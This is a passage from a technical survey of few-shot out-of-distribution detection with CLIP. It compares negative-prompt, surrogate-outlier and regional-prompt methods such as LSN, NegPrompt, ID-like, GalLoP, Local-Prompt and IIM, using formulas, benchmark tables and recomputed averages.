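LoCoOp and the methods most like it train the class prompts so that none of them matches unfamiliar material much better than the others. Another approach gives CLIP extra text that stands for "none of these". The detector could then reject a photograph of a wolf if it matches the extra text better than it matches "dog". CLIP handles the most obvious extra text, "not a photo of a dog", badly.

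### What CLIP does with the word "not"

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Negative Prompts*, gave CLIP a picture of an elephant and two texts, "not a photo of an elephant" and "not a photo of a dog". CLIP assigned the first text, which is false, a probability of 1.00. They also found that CLIP matches "not a photo of a cat" more closely to a photo of a cat than to a photo of a tiger.

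The word "not" does have some effect. For a picture that showed neither a dog nor a cat, CLIP scored "a photo of a dog" above "a photo of a cat" by 0.71 to 0.29. When Nie and colleagues changed the second text to "not a photo of a cat", it scored higher than the dog text, by 0.66 to 0.34. They then took images from the four OOD collections of the standard benchmark and had CLIP choose between "a photo of a [class]" and "not a photo of a [class]" for ImageNet's classes. It mostly chose the negated text, which is correct for these images. But the test had no images of the classes themselves, so a general tendency to choose the negated wording would give the same result.

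Nie and colleagues suspect CLIP's training method, citing earlier evidence that such models treat a sentence much like a bag of words. Their explanation is plausible because captions on the internet rarely mention what a picture lacks. A caption containing "elephant" usually accompanies a picture of an elephant, and the class name dominates the text vector whatever words surround it.

CLIPN, a 2023 method by Wang and colleagues, addressed this by training a second text encoder for negated prompts. It needs no labelled images of the user's classes, but it needs a large external collection of captioned images. Nie and colleagues say this was CC3M, with about 3 million images, while Lee, Chen and Wu say in *Harnessing Large Language and Vision-Language Models for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) that it was the larger CC12M. On the standard benchmark, CLIPN reached an average FPR95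 of 31.10% and an AUROC of 93.10%, compared with about 43% and 91% for untuned MCM. The few-shot methods try to get a similar effect by tuning prompt vectors while keeping both of CLIP's encoders frozen.

### LSN: separate negative prompts for every class

Nie and colleagues call their method Learn to Say No (LSN). It first learns ordinary class prompts with CoOp or CoCoOp. It then learns negative prompts for each class, made of 16 context vectors and the class name. The negative prompt for "cat" should match cats poorly and everything else well. If $n_c$ is the similarity between an image and the negative prompt for class $c$, the loss for an image of class $y$ is

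$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{neg}} = -\log \frac{\exp(-n_y/\tau)}{\sum_{c=1}^{M}\exp(-n_c/\tau)}.$$

LSN trains its negative prompts with CoOp's cross-entropy, but with the signs of the similarities reversed. Training on a photo of a cat lowers its similarity to "not cat" and raises its similarity to "not horse" and "not rabbit". LSN uses no surrogate outliers, because images of the other ID classes are its examples of what is not a cat.

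Many different features can show that something is not a cat, so LSN learns three negative prompts per class. A second loss term, with a weight of 0.1, penalises the cosine similarity between them.

The detection score subtracts a negative term from MCM:

$$S_{\text{LSN}}(x) = \max_c \frac{\exp(s_c)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)} - \min_c \frac{\exp(n_c/5)}{\sum_j \exp(n_j/5)}.$$

With the approximation for MCM at small similarities, this becomes

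$$S_{\text{LSN}} \approx \frac{1}{M}\Big[(s_{\max} - \bar{s}) + \tfrac{1}{5}(\bar{n} - n_{\min})\Big].$$

An image scores high if one class prompt fits it unusually well and one negative prompt fits it unusually badly. The factor of five matches the ratio of the training temperatures, 0.01 for the class prompts and 0.05 for the negative ones. The maximum and the minimum need not come from the same class. A tiger could match "cat" best and "not leopard" worst, and both terms would raise its score, although the first suggests a cat and the second a leopard.

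On ImageNet-1K, adding LSN to CoCoOp lowered the average FPR95 from 38.63% to 30.22% and raised the AUROC from 91.61% to 92.96%. Adding it to CoOp lowered the FPR95 from 38.83% to 31.97%. LSN achieved these gains with 64 images per class, four times the usual few-shot maximum, whereas LoCoOp with GL-MCM reached an FPR95 of 28.66% with 16 images per class.

Nie and colleagues used that many images because they varied the number from 4 to 128 and found that negative prompts perform poorly with few images. This may be because the method has so many parameters to train. Three prompts of 16 vectors for each of 1,000 classes come to 24.6 million trainable numbers, compared with 8,192 for CoOp.

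Most of their ablations used 100 ImageNet classes and 128 images per class:

| LSN on 100 ImageNet classes | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|
| CoCoOp's class prompts only | 14.86 |
| Three class prompts per class, no negative prompts | 15.21 |
| Negative prompts, class prompts not learned | 14.58 |
| Both, without the penalty on similar negative prompts | 10.73 |
| Both, with the penalty | 8.56 |

Adding more prompts does not help by itself, so the negative loss must also contribute. In another comparison, one negative prompt shared by all classes gave an FPR95 of 81.27%, while separate prompts for each class gave 21.94%. Leaving the class name out of the separate prompts raised it only slightly, to 22.48%, so the learned vectors contain nearly all the information about what a class is not.

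### NegPrompt: two negative templates for all classes

Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Transferable Negative Prompts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reached the opposite conclusion about sharing prompts across classes. Their method, NegPrompt, learns two negative templates and attaches each to every class name. Because only the name changes, the templates can also be paired with the names of classes that had no training images, and Li and colleagues tested this.

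Training has two stages. CoOp learns the class prompts for 100 epochs, and NegPrompt then freezes them and trains the templates for 10 epochs with three losses:

- The first compares each ID image with all the negative prompts, turns the similarities into probabilities with a softmax, and pushes these towards a uniform distribution.
- The second, with a weight of 0.1, rewards similarity between each negative prompt and the class prompt for the same name.
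- The third, with a weight of 0.05, penalises similarity between the two negative prompts of a class.

The first loss only evens out the negative prompts' similarities to an ID image, although Li and colleagues describe it as moving the prompts away from ID images. With $N$ negative prompts and probability $q_j$ for prompt $j$, its derivative with respect to that prompt's similarity is $(q_j - 1/N)/\tau$, so training lowers the similarity of prompts whose $q_j$ is above $1/N$ and raises the others. Adding 0.05 to all the similarities would leave the loss unchanged. For a photo of a dog, the negative prompt containing the word "dog" probably starts out as the best match, and training removes that advantage.

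The second loss ties the negative prompts to the class prompts. Li and colleagues worried that without it, training could reach a trivial solution in which the negative prompts are far from every image, familiar or not, and therefore useless. The loss should keep them near the classes, where they can compete with the class prompts for images that resemble a class without belonging to it.

That competition takes place in the score, which is MCM with the negative prompts added to the denominator:

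$$S_{\text{Neg}}(x) = \max_i \frac{\exp(s_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/\tau) + \sum_{l,j}\exp(n_{l,j}/\tau)},$$

where $n_{l,j}$ is the similarity to template $l$ with the name of class $j$. Take two classes, dog and cat, one template and a temperature of 0.01. A photo of a dog has similarities of 0.30 and 0.20 to the class prompts and 0.24 and 0.22 to the negative ones, and scores 99.7%. A wolf has 0.26 and 0.20 to the class prompts and 0.27 and 0.22 to the negative ones, and scores 27%. Without the negative prompts it would have scored 99.8%.

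This use of the prompts may explain why sharing a template across classes works for NegPrompt but fails for LSN. In LSN, "not cat" has to match cat images less well than it matches all other images. A shared template would therefore have to reverse the effect of every class name, which is difficult because the text encoder largely ignores negation. NegPrompt only needs a negative prompt that stays close to "cat" but matches cat images less well than "cat" does.

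With 16 images per class, NegPrompt had an average FPR95 of 23.01% and an AUROC of 94.81% on the standard benchmark. Its FPR95 was 6.32% on iNaturalist, 22.89% on SUN, 27.60% on Places and 35.21% on Textures. LoCoOp's FPR95 was 9.7 points higher on iNaturalist but only half a point higher on SUN. NegPrompt's ID accuracy was 72.1%, the same as CoOp's, as expected with frozen class prompts.

Li and colleagues' method improves on CoOp's average FPR95 by about 16 points, not the 28 or so they report. They made an arithmetic error in CoOp's average, listing it as 51.68% when its four results average 38.94%.

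Training the class prompts and the templates together raised the FPR95 to 90.07% and cut ID accuracy to 62.8%. Using one template instead of two raised the FPR95 from 25.86% to 27.46%. The baseline for these ablations has the same results as a run using images from only a tenth of the classes, so the ablations do not apply directly to the 23.01% model.

### ID-like: random crops as hard outliers

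Bai, Han and colleagues (2023) returned to using surrogate outliers in *ID-like Prompt Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Their method takes 256 random crops of each training image and compares each crop with "a photo of a [class]" for the image's class. It keeps the 32 best matches as extra ID images and the 32 worst as outliers. The worst matches should contain parts of the object's surroundings, or fragments of the object too small to identify it. Bai and colleagues regard these crops as hard outliers because they share features with the class without showing it properly.

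ID-like learns one prompt per class and 100 OOD prompts that contain no class name. With $o_c$ as the similarity between an image and OOD prompt $c$, the class prompts' share of the total probability is

$$P(x) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{M} \exp(s_k/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{M} \exp(s_k/\tau) + \sum_{c=1}^{100}\exp(o_c/\tau)}.$$

This share is also the detection score. The ID crops train the prompts through a cross-entropy loss that includes the OOD prompts in its denominator. Bai and colleagues considered two losses for the outlier crops, $-\log(1-P)$ and $\log P$, and chose the second because it worked better in practice. A third loss term lowers the average similarity between OOD prompts.

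Both outlier losses fall when $P$ falls, but they weight crops differently. The derivative with respect to the log-odds of $P$ has magnitude $P$ for the first loss and $1-P$ for the second. For a crop with $P = 0.95$, perhaps because it shows most of a dog, these magnitudes are 0.95 and 0.05. The second loss is safer when the selection has wrongly labelled part of the object as an outlier, but it also gives the least weight to the crops that most resemble the ID classes, which are the cases the method is named after.

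The OOD prompts and the score account for nearly all of the improvement. With one image per class, MCM on the class prompts alone had an FPR95 of 49.57% over iNaturalist, Places and Textures, worse than the 44.46% of untuned MCM. Adding the OOD prompts to MCM's denominator gave 44.18%, and using $P$ gave 27.69%. One advantage of $P$ is that it sums over the class prompts. A dog that matches several breeds almost equally well has a low maximum probability, but its total probability over all breeds is still high.

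### The missing fourth dataset

Bai and colleagues' headline FPR95 averages for ID-like, 27.69% with one image per class and 26.08% with four, leave out SUN. On SUN, ID-like's FPR95 was 44.02% and 42.03%, compared with about 33% for LoCoOp in the same tables and 37.67% for untuned MCM. Including SUN raises the averages to 31.78% and 30.07%. The AUROC with four images is 93.68%.

Bai and colleagues excluded SUN because 145 of the 400 images they inspected belonged to ImageNet classes. They kept Places, though they acknowledge that it may have similar problems. Bitterwolf and colleagues found ImageNet objects in 59.5% of Places images, a larger share than Bai and colleagues found in SUN.

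The choice of datasets also affects the size of ID-like's lead. With four images per class, ID-like beats LoCoOp by 12.16 points over three datasets and by 6.9 over all four. The LoCoOp figures used in that comparison match LoCoOp's results with MCM scoring. With GL-MCM scoring, Yu and colleagues measured 29.42% for four-shot LoCoOp, about the same as ID-like.

ID-like does much better on the other datasets. With four images per class, its FPR95 was 8.98% on iNaturalist and 25.27% on Textures, compared with 29.45% and 44.15% for LoCoOp. With one image per class, its ID accuracy also rose to 68.28%, whereas CoOp's and LoCoOp's fell slightly below untuned CLIP's.

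### Crops compared with background patches

A crop goes through the whole image encoder, so its feature is less noisy than LoCoOp's patch features. Crops also vary in size and can show a whole bush or half a dog, while a patch covers only a small square.

Better features take more computation. LoCoOp gets its 196 patch features from a single pass through the encoder, whereas ID-like needs 256 passes per training image. With four images for each of 1,000 classes, that is about a million passes, close to the number needed to encode the full ImageNet training set once.

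Both methods use CLIP to identify background, so the selection errors that Yu and colleagues criticised can affect both. The crop rule has an extra weakness because it always takes the 32 worst crops. If a dog fills the frame, all 256 crops show the dog, but 32 of them are still treated as outliers. LoCoOp's rank rule does not have to select any patches from such an image.

The two methods' gains over CoOp also came from different test sets, SUN and Places for LoCoOp and iNaturalist and Textures for ID-like. Bai and colleagues suggest that ID-like's crops often contain textures, plants and animals from the background, which would help on iNaturalist and Textures. But LoCoOp's patches come from the same backgrounds, and NegPrompt, which trains on no outliers, has an even lower FPR95 on iNaturalist than ID-like. Explicit OOD prompts, which LoCoOp lacks, therefore seem likely to explain much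 of the difference. Bai and colleagues did not test this directly by training ID-like's prompts on LoCoOp's patches.

They compared crops with outliers from other collections, apparently with 100 ImageNet classes as the ID data. The rows list the data used to train the OOD prompts.

| FPR95 (%) | iNaturalist | Places | Textures | SUN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist images | 1.57 | 41.57 | 81.29 | 40.05 | 41.12 |
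| Places images | 30.68 | 10.64 | 75.57 | 22.62 | 34.88 |
| Textures images | 15.24 | 22.07 | 33.51 | 41.45 | 28.07 |
| Gaussian noise | 52.18 | 80.53 | 33.95 | 61.94 | 57.15 |
| Crops, 1 image per class | 10.82 | 26.60 | 20.41 | 41.94 | 24.94 |
| Crops, 4 images per class | 1.62 | 20.81 | 13.55 | 29.53 | 16.38 |

Crops did better on average than real outliers, even though each real collection had the advantage of appearing in its own test. The crops' variety probably explains this, which fits Hendrycks and colleagues' finding that outliers from more classes train better detectors. Bai and colleagues also tried CUB, a collection of bird photographs, as an "unrelated" source of outliers, and got an average of 61.83%. CUB was a poor choice because it includes jays and red-breasted mergansers, which are also ImageNet classes.

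### Names from outside the task

A method can learn what is unfamiliar from ID images, or it can use class names from other datasets. *Adaptive Multi-prompt Contrastive Network for Few-shot Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Easwaran and Genest, 2025) combines both ideas in a method called AMCN, which learns ordinary class prompts and two sets of 50 OOD prompts. Prompts in the first set have learnable context vectors followed by a real class name from another dataset, such as "chair" when the ID classes are the ten CIFAR-10 classes. In the second set, the name is also learnable and starts from one of those real names.

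AMCN's total loss has four parts:

- a classification loss in which each image's class prompt competes with the OOD prompts, together with terms that balance the scores within and across classes;
- a penalty, with a weight of 0.4, if an image lies closer to the average OOD prompt than to its class prompt;
- a term, with a weight of 0.2, that pulls the OOD prompts with learned names towards those with real names;
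- a second contrastive loss between ID and OOD prompts, with a weight of 0.8.

AMCN also gives every class its own boundary, because some classes vary more than others. For each class it computes a score for the training images, takes the mean $\mu_c$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and sets the threshold to

$$P_c = \lambda\mu_c + (1-\lambda)\sigma_c.$$

An image is OOD if every class rejects it.

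The formulas need correcting before anyone can implement them. The standard deviation formula divides by the number of training images minus one, which is zero in the one-shot setting. The printed rule rejects an image when its score for a class is above the threshold, even though a higher score means a better fit. This inequality is probably reversed, since the update rule that follows treats low scores as unfamiliar. The fourth loss, as printed, would also raise the similarity between ID images and the OOD prompts, which works against the purpose of the first loss.

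AMCN's printed averages do not match its results either. Fang and colleagues give an average FPR95 of 30.87% for one image per class and 30.56% for eight, but the four datasets average 28.51% and 28.03%. Using eight images per class instead of one therefore lowered the recomputed average by only half a point. At one shot, nearly all of AMCN's gain over SCT is on Textures, where FPR95 fell from 48.87% to 39.16%. On the other three datasets, the two methods differ by at most 0.32 points. Replacing a fixed threshold with class-specific ones lowered AMCN's one-shot FPR95 on iNaturalist from 20.70% to 18.84%.

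*LAPT* (Zhang et al., 2024) needs only the names of the ID classes, not labelled photographs. According to the survey by Miyai and colleagues, it automatically generates or retrieves training images for these classes, then tunes prompts to separate ID class names from OOD ones. Miyai and colleagues class it as a more efficient form of few-shot detection, although it has no number of shots in the usual sense. Zhang et al. report that it consistently outperforms handwritten prompts, improves ID accuracy, and copes better when ID images change in style. Its performance must depend on whether the collected images show the named classes, since nobody checks them by hand.

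Lee and colleagues build on NegLabel instead of learning negative prompts. NegLabel, a method by Jiang and colleagues, picks words that are far from the ID class names out of WordNet, a large dictionary of English concepts. For each candidate word, it computes the similarity to every class name and takes a fixed quantile of those similarities, then keeps the words with the lowest values. An image scores high if it matches the class names better than the chosen words.

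ImageNet's many dog breeds can distort the quantile, so Lee and colleagues ask a language model to group the classes into broader ones and describe each group's typical background. They subtract the background's text vector from the group's and compare the candidate words with the result. This lowered FPR95 from NegLabel's 25.40% to 21.34% without any training images. Grouping alone gave 26.44%, so the gain depends on subtracting the background. Four different language models gave similar results, between 20.18% and 22.07%.

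Few-shot tuning then adapts the model to the user's images in two phases, starting with the class prompts. One loss makes each image match its class better than the hardest group of negative words, and another makes outlier crops match the background descriptions better than the classes. The outliers are the two worst of 256 random crops, as in ID-like. The second phase freezes the prompts and tunes a learnable vector in the image encoder's input. At test time, the method averages each learned class vector with the original to preserve some of CLIP's general knowledge.

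With four images per class, the FPR95 was 16.01%. With 16, it was 10.40%, and the AUROC was 97.67%. Training took 200 minutes on one graphics card. The FPR95 of 16.03% on Places is suspiciously low because, by Bitterwolf and colleagues' count, reaching it means rejecting nearly three quarters of the Places images that contain ImageNet objects.

The following table gives the averages over all four OOD sets. The averages for ID-like and AMCN were recomputed from their results on each set. LoCoOp, scored with GL-MCM, has no negative prompts and serves as the reference.

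| Method | Images per class | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoOp | 16 | 28.66 | 93.52 |
| CLIPN | 0 | 31.10 | 93.10 |
| LSN with CoCoOp | 64 | 30.22 | 92.96 |
| NegPrompt | 16 | 23.01 | 94.81 |
| ID-like | 1 | 31.78 | 93.49 |
| ID-like | 4 | 30.07 | 93.68 |
| AMCN | 1 | 28.51 | 93.42 |
| AMCN | 8 | 28.03 | 95.04 |
| Lee and colleagues | 0 | 21.34 | 94.90 |
| Lee and colleagues | 4 | 16.01 | 96.25 |
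| Lee and colleagues | 16 | 10.40 | 97.67 |

Other teams have since rerun ID-like and NegPrompt, and their results are a better basis for ranking the two methods than the figures in the original papers.

### Keeping negative prompts from learning the leftovers

A negative prompt trained only on the backgrounds of a few photographs may learn to describe lawns and walls, which would help it reject an image of a meadow but not one of a wolf. The comparison of outlier sources shows how narrow negative prompts can become. When trained on iNaturalist's plants, they wrongly accepted 1.57% of the iNaturalist test images as in-distribution, but 81.29% of the Textures images.

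LSN, NegPrompt and ID-like all use the usual safeguard, a penalty on similar negative prompts. In LSN, it lowered FPR95 by about two points. The penalty spreads the prompts out, but not necessarily towards things the detector will meet. ID-like has little else to prevent the problem, since its 100 OOD prompts contain no class names and learn only from crops. Bai and colleagues present them as "dog-like" prompts that would catch a wolf, but nothing links a particular prompt to dogs.

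NegPrompt requires each negative prompt to stay close to the text for one class, but LSN does not. LSN's examples of "not cat" come from all the other ID classes, so its prompts may learn what those classes have in common and fail on an animal unlike any of them.

Real words offer a different kind of protection because their meaning comes from CLIP's pre-training, not from the few training images. AMCN pulls its learned names towards real ones for this reason. The benefit was small in its ablation on Textures, where removing the prompts with real names raised the one-shot FPR95 from 39.16% to 40.52%. *Activation Matters* points out that fixed words chosen for being far from the ID classes may also match unfamiliar images poorly. It proposes choosing words during testing instead, based on how strongly the images match them.

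The best choice of words depends on the unfamiliar images one expects. NegLabel leaves out words for animals and food because ImageNet has so many classes of both. Lee and colleagues tested their own word selection with and without this filter, using no training images. The filter raised the AUROC on the standard benchmark from 94.90% to 95.51%, but lowered it on near-OOD images from 81.04% to 72.52%. Without animal words, a detector can match a wolf only with the dog breeds, but this hardly lowers its score on the standard benchmark, which contains plants, scenery and textures.

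## Do image regions need prompts of their own?

LoCoOp and SCT tune one set of class prompts and use patches only to correct those prompts. The GL-MCM score then compares the prompts with both the whole image and single patches. But a prompt that matches a whole photograph of a dog may match a patch of its fur poorly, because CLIP's pre-training never paired patches with text. Several methods therefore train some of their prompts on regions.

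In *GalLoP*, Lafon, Ramzi and colleagues (2024) measured the mismatch on ImageNet-1K with 16 training images per class. They classified images and rejected out-of-distribution ones using the global feature alone, the patch features alone, and both together. The CoOp row uses one learned prompt for the global feature and another for the patches.

| Accuracy / FPR95 (%) | Global feature | Patches | Both |
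|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned CLIP | 66.6 / 42.8 | 12.5 / 73.3 | 61.1 / 35.5 |
| CoOp, separate prompts | 71.4 / 39.1 | 41.2 / 65.2 | 69.5 / 33.7 |
| GalLoP | 72.0 / 37.0 | 70.9 / 36.0 | 75.1 / 27.3 |

Patches are nearly useless for classification with the handwritten prompt. Learning a separate prompt for them more than triples their accuracy, but adding the patches to the global feature still makes CoOp a worse classifier. CoOp with two prompts, one for each kind of feature, also rejects out-of-distribution images less well (33.7%, where lower is better) than Miyai and colleagues' CoOp, which uses one prompt for both (30.67%). The comparison is rough because the two-prompt result comes from Lafon and colleagues, whose CoOp is also about two points worse on the global feature, but it gives no evidence that a separate prompt helps by itself.

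### Training on the most relevant patches

GalLoP (Global-Local Prompts) does much better with patches because it ignores most of them. For class $c$ with text vector $t_c$, it averages only the $k$ highest patch similarities:

$$\operatorname{sim}_k(x, c) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top-}k} \cos\big(h(F(v_i)),\, t_c\big).$$

$h$ is a learned linear projection that starts as the identity, so training begins with CLIP's own patch features. The average replaces the global similarity in CoOp's cross-entropy loss. Suppose a photograph has four patches, with similarities of 0.30, 0.28, 0.15 and 0.13 to "dog" and 0.22, 0.22, 0.21 and 0.21 to "cat". Both classes average 0.215 over all four patches, but averaging only the two highest similarities for each class gives 0.29 for dog and 0.22 for cat.

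In Lafon and colleagues' ablations that classify images from patches alone, averaging the best patches instead of all of them raises untuned CLIP's accuracy from 12.5% to about 31%. Learning the prompt raises it to about 59%, and adding the projection raises it to about 69%.

The full version of GalLoP has four local prompts, which average over 10, 20, 30 and 40 patches, and four global prompts. All the global prompts start as "a photo of a", so training them with the same loss would keep them identical. GalLoP prevents this by training only one of the four, chosen at random, on each image. The eight prompts contain 16,384 trainable numbers. Lafon and colleagues report about 0.6 million in total, so nearly all of the rest must belong to the projection.

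GalLoP trains without outliers and uses GL-MCM at test time. Its FPR95 of 27.3% and AUROC of 93.2% are close to LoCoOp's 28.7% and 93.5%. Its accuracy is more clearly better, at 75.1% against LoCoOp's 71.5%. Training on regions thus let GalLoP reject outliers about as well as LoCoOp does with its background loss, without the drop in accuracy.

### Adapting the patch features can hurt rejection

The projection that helps GalLoP classify images may also make unfamiliar images harder to reject. Its training images all show listed classes, so nothing in training stops it from moving a patch of forest closer to one of those classes.

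Kizaroğlu, Küçüktaş and colleagues (2026), in *Local-Global Prompt Learning via Sparse Optimal Transport*, tested this on their successor to GalLoP, SOT-GLP. It gives every class four local prompts of its own and selects ten patches per class for them to share. An optimal transport step then divides the patches among the prompts so that each prompt gets an equal share. Suppose a patch of a dog's head has similarities of 0.30 and 0.28 to two prompts, and a patch of its tail has 0.26 and 0.20. Both prompts would choose the head if they could. With equal shares, the best total is 0.54, which assigns the tail to one prompt and the head to the other. (The actual method uses a softened version of this assignment.)

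| FPR95 (%), 16 shots | With projection | Without projection |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 10.4 | 11.2 |
| SUN | 31.7 | 24.8 |
| Places | 39.2 | 31.1 |
| Textures | 31.2 | 28.0 |
| Average | 28.1 | 23.8 |

Removing the projection lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points on ImageNet, but by 0.9 points on average over 11 datasets and by 3.8 on a set of aircraft models. Kizaroğlu and colleagues attribute the better rejection to keeping CLIP's original feature space. The losses on SUN and Places fit that explanation, but Lafon and colleagues did not report GalLoP's rejection without its projection, so it is unclear whether the same trade-off applies to GalLoP.

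SOT-GLP also needs a second stream of patch features at test time. This raises the computation per image by 31%, from 44.9 to 58.8 billion operations, although the paper reports an increase of about 24%.

### Local-Prompt trains regions on outliers too

*Local-Prompt* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) leaves CLIP's patch features unchanged and adds surrogate outliers. It keeps the handwritten prompt "a photo of a [class]" for the global feature and trains separate prompts on regions only, because an unfamiliar image that is hard to detect may resemble a known class overall and differ in just one area, as a tiger differs from a cat.

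Local-Prompt finds its outliers among random crops, as ID-like does, but takes 24 per image instead of 256. The eight crops that best match the handwritten prompt for the image's class serve as positive examples, and the worst match serves as a negative one. Local-Prompt has one local prompt for each class and 300 local negative prompts, which are meant to match anything outside the listed classes. With 16 vectors each, the negative prompts alone have about 2.5 million trainable parameters.

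Let $A_k(x, t)$ be the sum of the $k$ largest values of $\exp(\cos(F(v_i), t)/T)$ over the patches of crop $x$, where $T$ is the temperature. With class prompts $t_m$ and negative prompts $\hat t_n$, the losses for a positive crop $x^+$ of class $y$ and a negative crop $x^-$ are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pos}} = -\log\frac{A_k(x^+, t_y)}{\sum_m A_k(x^+, t_m) + \sum_n A_k(x^+, \hat t_n)},$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{neg}} = -\log\frac{\sum_n A_k(x^-, \hat t_n)}{\sum_m A_k(x^-, t_m) + \sum_n A_k(x^-, \hat t_n)}.$$

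Training uses $k = 50$. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$ is the usual penalty on similar negative prompts, computed here as their average cosine similarity. The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pos}} + 5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{neg}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$.

Zeng and colleagues set $T$ to 1 by default. If they also train at this temperature, each of the 1,300 prompts starts with a probability of roughly 1/1,300, and the positive loss pushes all the wrong classes away about equally. CoOp, at a temperature of 0.01, mainly pushes away the wrong classes most similar to the image. Pushing them all equally would widen the gap between the right class and the average class, which MCM also measures.

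The detection score, Regional-MCM or R-MCM, extends GL-MCM. It adds to the MCM score the mean of the $k$ largest patch probabilities, with the negative prompts in the denominator:

$$S_{\text{R-MCM}}(x) = S_{\text{MCM}}(x) + \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{top-}k}\left\{\frac{\exp(s_{m,i})}{\sum_j \exp(s_{j,i}) + \sum_n \exp(\hat s_{n,i})}\right\}.$$

Here $s_{m,i}$ and $\hat s_{n,i}$ are the similarities of patch $i$ to the local class prompts and the negative prompts, and $k = 10$ at test time. GL-MCM uses only the largest value, so one noisy patch can make it accept an unfamiliar image.

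Like Mambo's background prompt, a single negative prompt barely changes this score, but 300 together can change it. If all similarities are 0.20, raising the similarities of all 300 negative prompts by 0.10 lowers the patch's class probabilities by about 2.4%, while raising a class's own similarity by 0.10 increases its probability by about 10%.

### What Local-Prompt's ablations support

Training on more images brought Local-Prompt no clear gain on the standard benchmark, where its average FPR95 was 27.66% with four images per class, 27.27% with eight and 28.27% with sixteen. At 16 shots, its advantage over LoCoOp was largest on iNaturalist (8.71% against 16.05%), but it did worse on Textures (47.93% against 42.28%). Its 16-shot accuracy was 74.24%, about two points above LoCoOp's, because it also combines global and regional similarities for classification.

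The ablations use four images per class:

| Training | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive loss only | 30.85 | 92.90 |
| Adding the negative loss | 29.27 | 93.27 |
| Adding the diversity term (full method) | 28.77 | 93.48 |
| Full method without augmentation | 28.97 | 93.31 |

The positive loss accounts for most of the improvement, and the negative loss adds 1.6 points. Random cropping, the part of the method that takes the most compute, improves FPR95 by just 0.2 points over no augmentation. Other ways of making negative examples raised FPR95, to 33.21% for blanking out part of the image and 30.76% for adding noise. Using eight negative crops instead of one gave 30.04%. These differences are uncertain, because the full method scores 28.77% in these experiments and 27.66% in the main results at the same number of shots. Zeng and colleagues do not explain this gap, which is larger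 than the contribution of either the crops or the diversity term.

They also measured how regional training changes the similarities. Without it, the average similarity between the ten best-matching regions and the local prompts was 0.297 on ID images and 0.280 on OOD images. With it, the ID average rose to 0.312 and the OOD average fell to 0.273, which more than doubled the gap.

Local-Prompt also did well on a small near-OOD test between a set of 10 ImageNet classes and a set of 20. Some classes are similar across the two sets, such as sorrel horse and zebra or container ship and schooner, but others are not very close. Averaged over both directions, FPR95 was 5.05% for Local-Prompt, 8.75% for untuned MCM and 11.60% for LoCoOp. LoCoOp's background loss made CLIP worse than untuned on this test, while the regional prompts improved it.

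### Adding local prompts to other global prompts

Local-Prompt trains only on image regions, so a user can replace its handwritten global prompts with tuned ones at test time. Zeng and colleagues say this works with any method for tuning global prompts, but they tested it only with LoCoOp. Using LoCoOp's prompts lowered the average FPR95 from 27.66% to 26.29% at four shots and from 28.27% to 24.52% at 16. The paper's headline gain of 5.17 points over LoCoOp comes from this combination; local prompts alone gain 3.80 points.

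Nearly all of the 16-shot gain comes from Textures, where FPR95 fell from 47.93% to 34.50%. Ordinary tuning of global prompts had also helped most on Textures, so the two kinds of prompt seem to fix different errors. At four shots, the combination made iNaturalist worse, raising FPR95 from 9.65% to 12.81%.

### Mining patches instead of crops

Intra-Image Mining (IIM) trains the same kinds of prompt without crops. Chen, Fang and Xue (2026), in *Intra-Image Mining and Symmetric Maximum Concept Matching*, rank the patches of a training image by their similarity to its class, then use the top 50 as positive examples and the next 50 as negatives. They leave the remaining 96 out of the negative loss because they expect patches far from the class to teach only trivial distinctions. In their ablation, using all 146 non-positive patches as negatives raised FPR95 from 27.81% to 29.31%.

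The losses have the same form as Local-Prompt's, except that the diversity term also covers the class prompts. The fixed numbers have the same weakness as ID-like's fixed number of crops, because if a dog fills the frame, part of the dog still counts as a negative example.

The change makes training much faster, since each image goes through the encoder once. With the same batch size and number of epochs, Chen and colleagues measured 26 minutes for IIM, 19 for LoCoOp and 275 for Local-Prompt. Local-Prompt took 58 minutes with its original settings. The times per batch imply about 2,000 training images, or four for each of 500 classes, so these are not the training times for ImageNet-1K. Zeng and colleagues report about four hours for four-shot tuning on one graphics card.

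IIM also comes with a new score, Symmetric Maximum Concept Matching (S-MCM). It adds a third term to R-MCM, in which the softmax runs over the patches instead of the classes:

$$S_{\text{t2i}}(x) = \frac{196}{M}\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{top-}k}\left\{\frac{\exp(s_{m,i})}{\sum_{h=1}^{196}\exp(s_{m,h})}\right\}.$$

When the similarities are small, each fraction times $196/M$ is approximately $(1 + s_{m,i} - \bar s_m)/M$, where $\bar s_m$ is the average similarity of class $m$ to all the patches. The term therefore measures how much the best patches stand out from the rest of the image.

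For example, a zebra on grassland might have four patches with similarities of 0.30, 0.20, 0.18 and 0.16 to "zebra", while a striped fabric has 0.29, 0.29, 0.28 and 0.28. Their best patches are nearly tied, but the softmax over patches gives 0.273 for the zebra and 0.251 for the fabric, which is barely above the minimum of 0.25. This may be why IIM does much better than Local-Prompt on Textures, with an FPR95 of 33.82% against 47.93% at 16 shots. But a zebra that fills the frame would lose this advantage, since all its patches match about equally well.

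### Separating the training from the score

IIM's average FPR95 on ImageNet-1K is 23.17% with four images per class and 21.37% with 16, the latter 6.9 points lower than Local-Prompt's. The two methods use different scores, so this gap reflects differences in both prompts and scoring. Chen and colleagues scored the same 16-shot prompts in five ways and also reported three of those scores for untuned CLIP. The table leaves out plain MCM.

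| Average FPR95 (%) | Untuned CLIP | IIM, 16 shots |
|---|---|---|
| GL-MCM | 35.47 | 32.9 |
| R-MCM without negative prompts | 33.57 | 26.8 |
| R-MCM | – | 25.1 |
| S-MCM without negative prompts | not reported | 23.0 |
| S-MCM | – | 21.4 |

(The published version gives 22.0% instead of 23.0%.) With R-MCM, IIM's prompts are about three points better than Local-Prompt's published result, so a little under half of IIM's lead comes from training and the rest from S-MCM.

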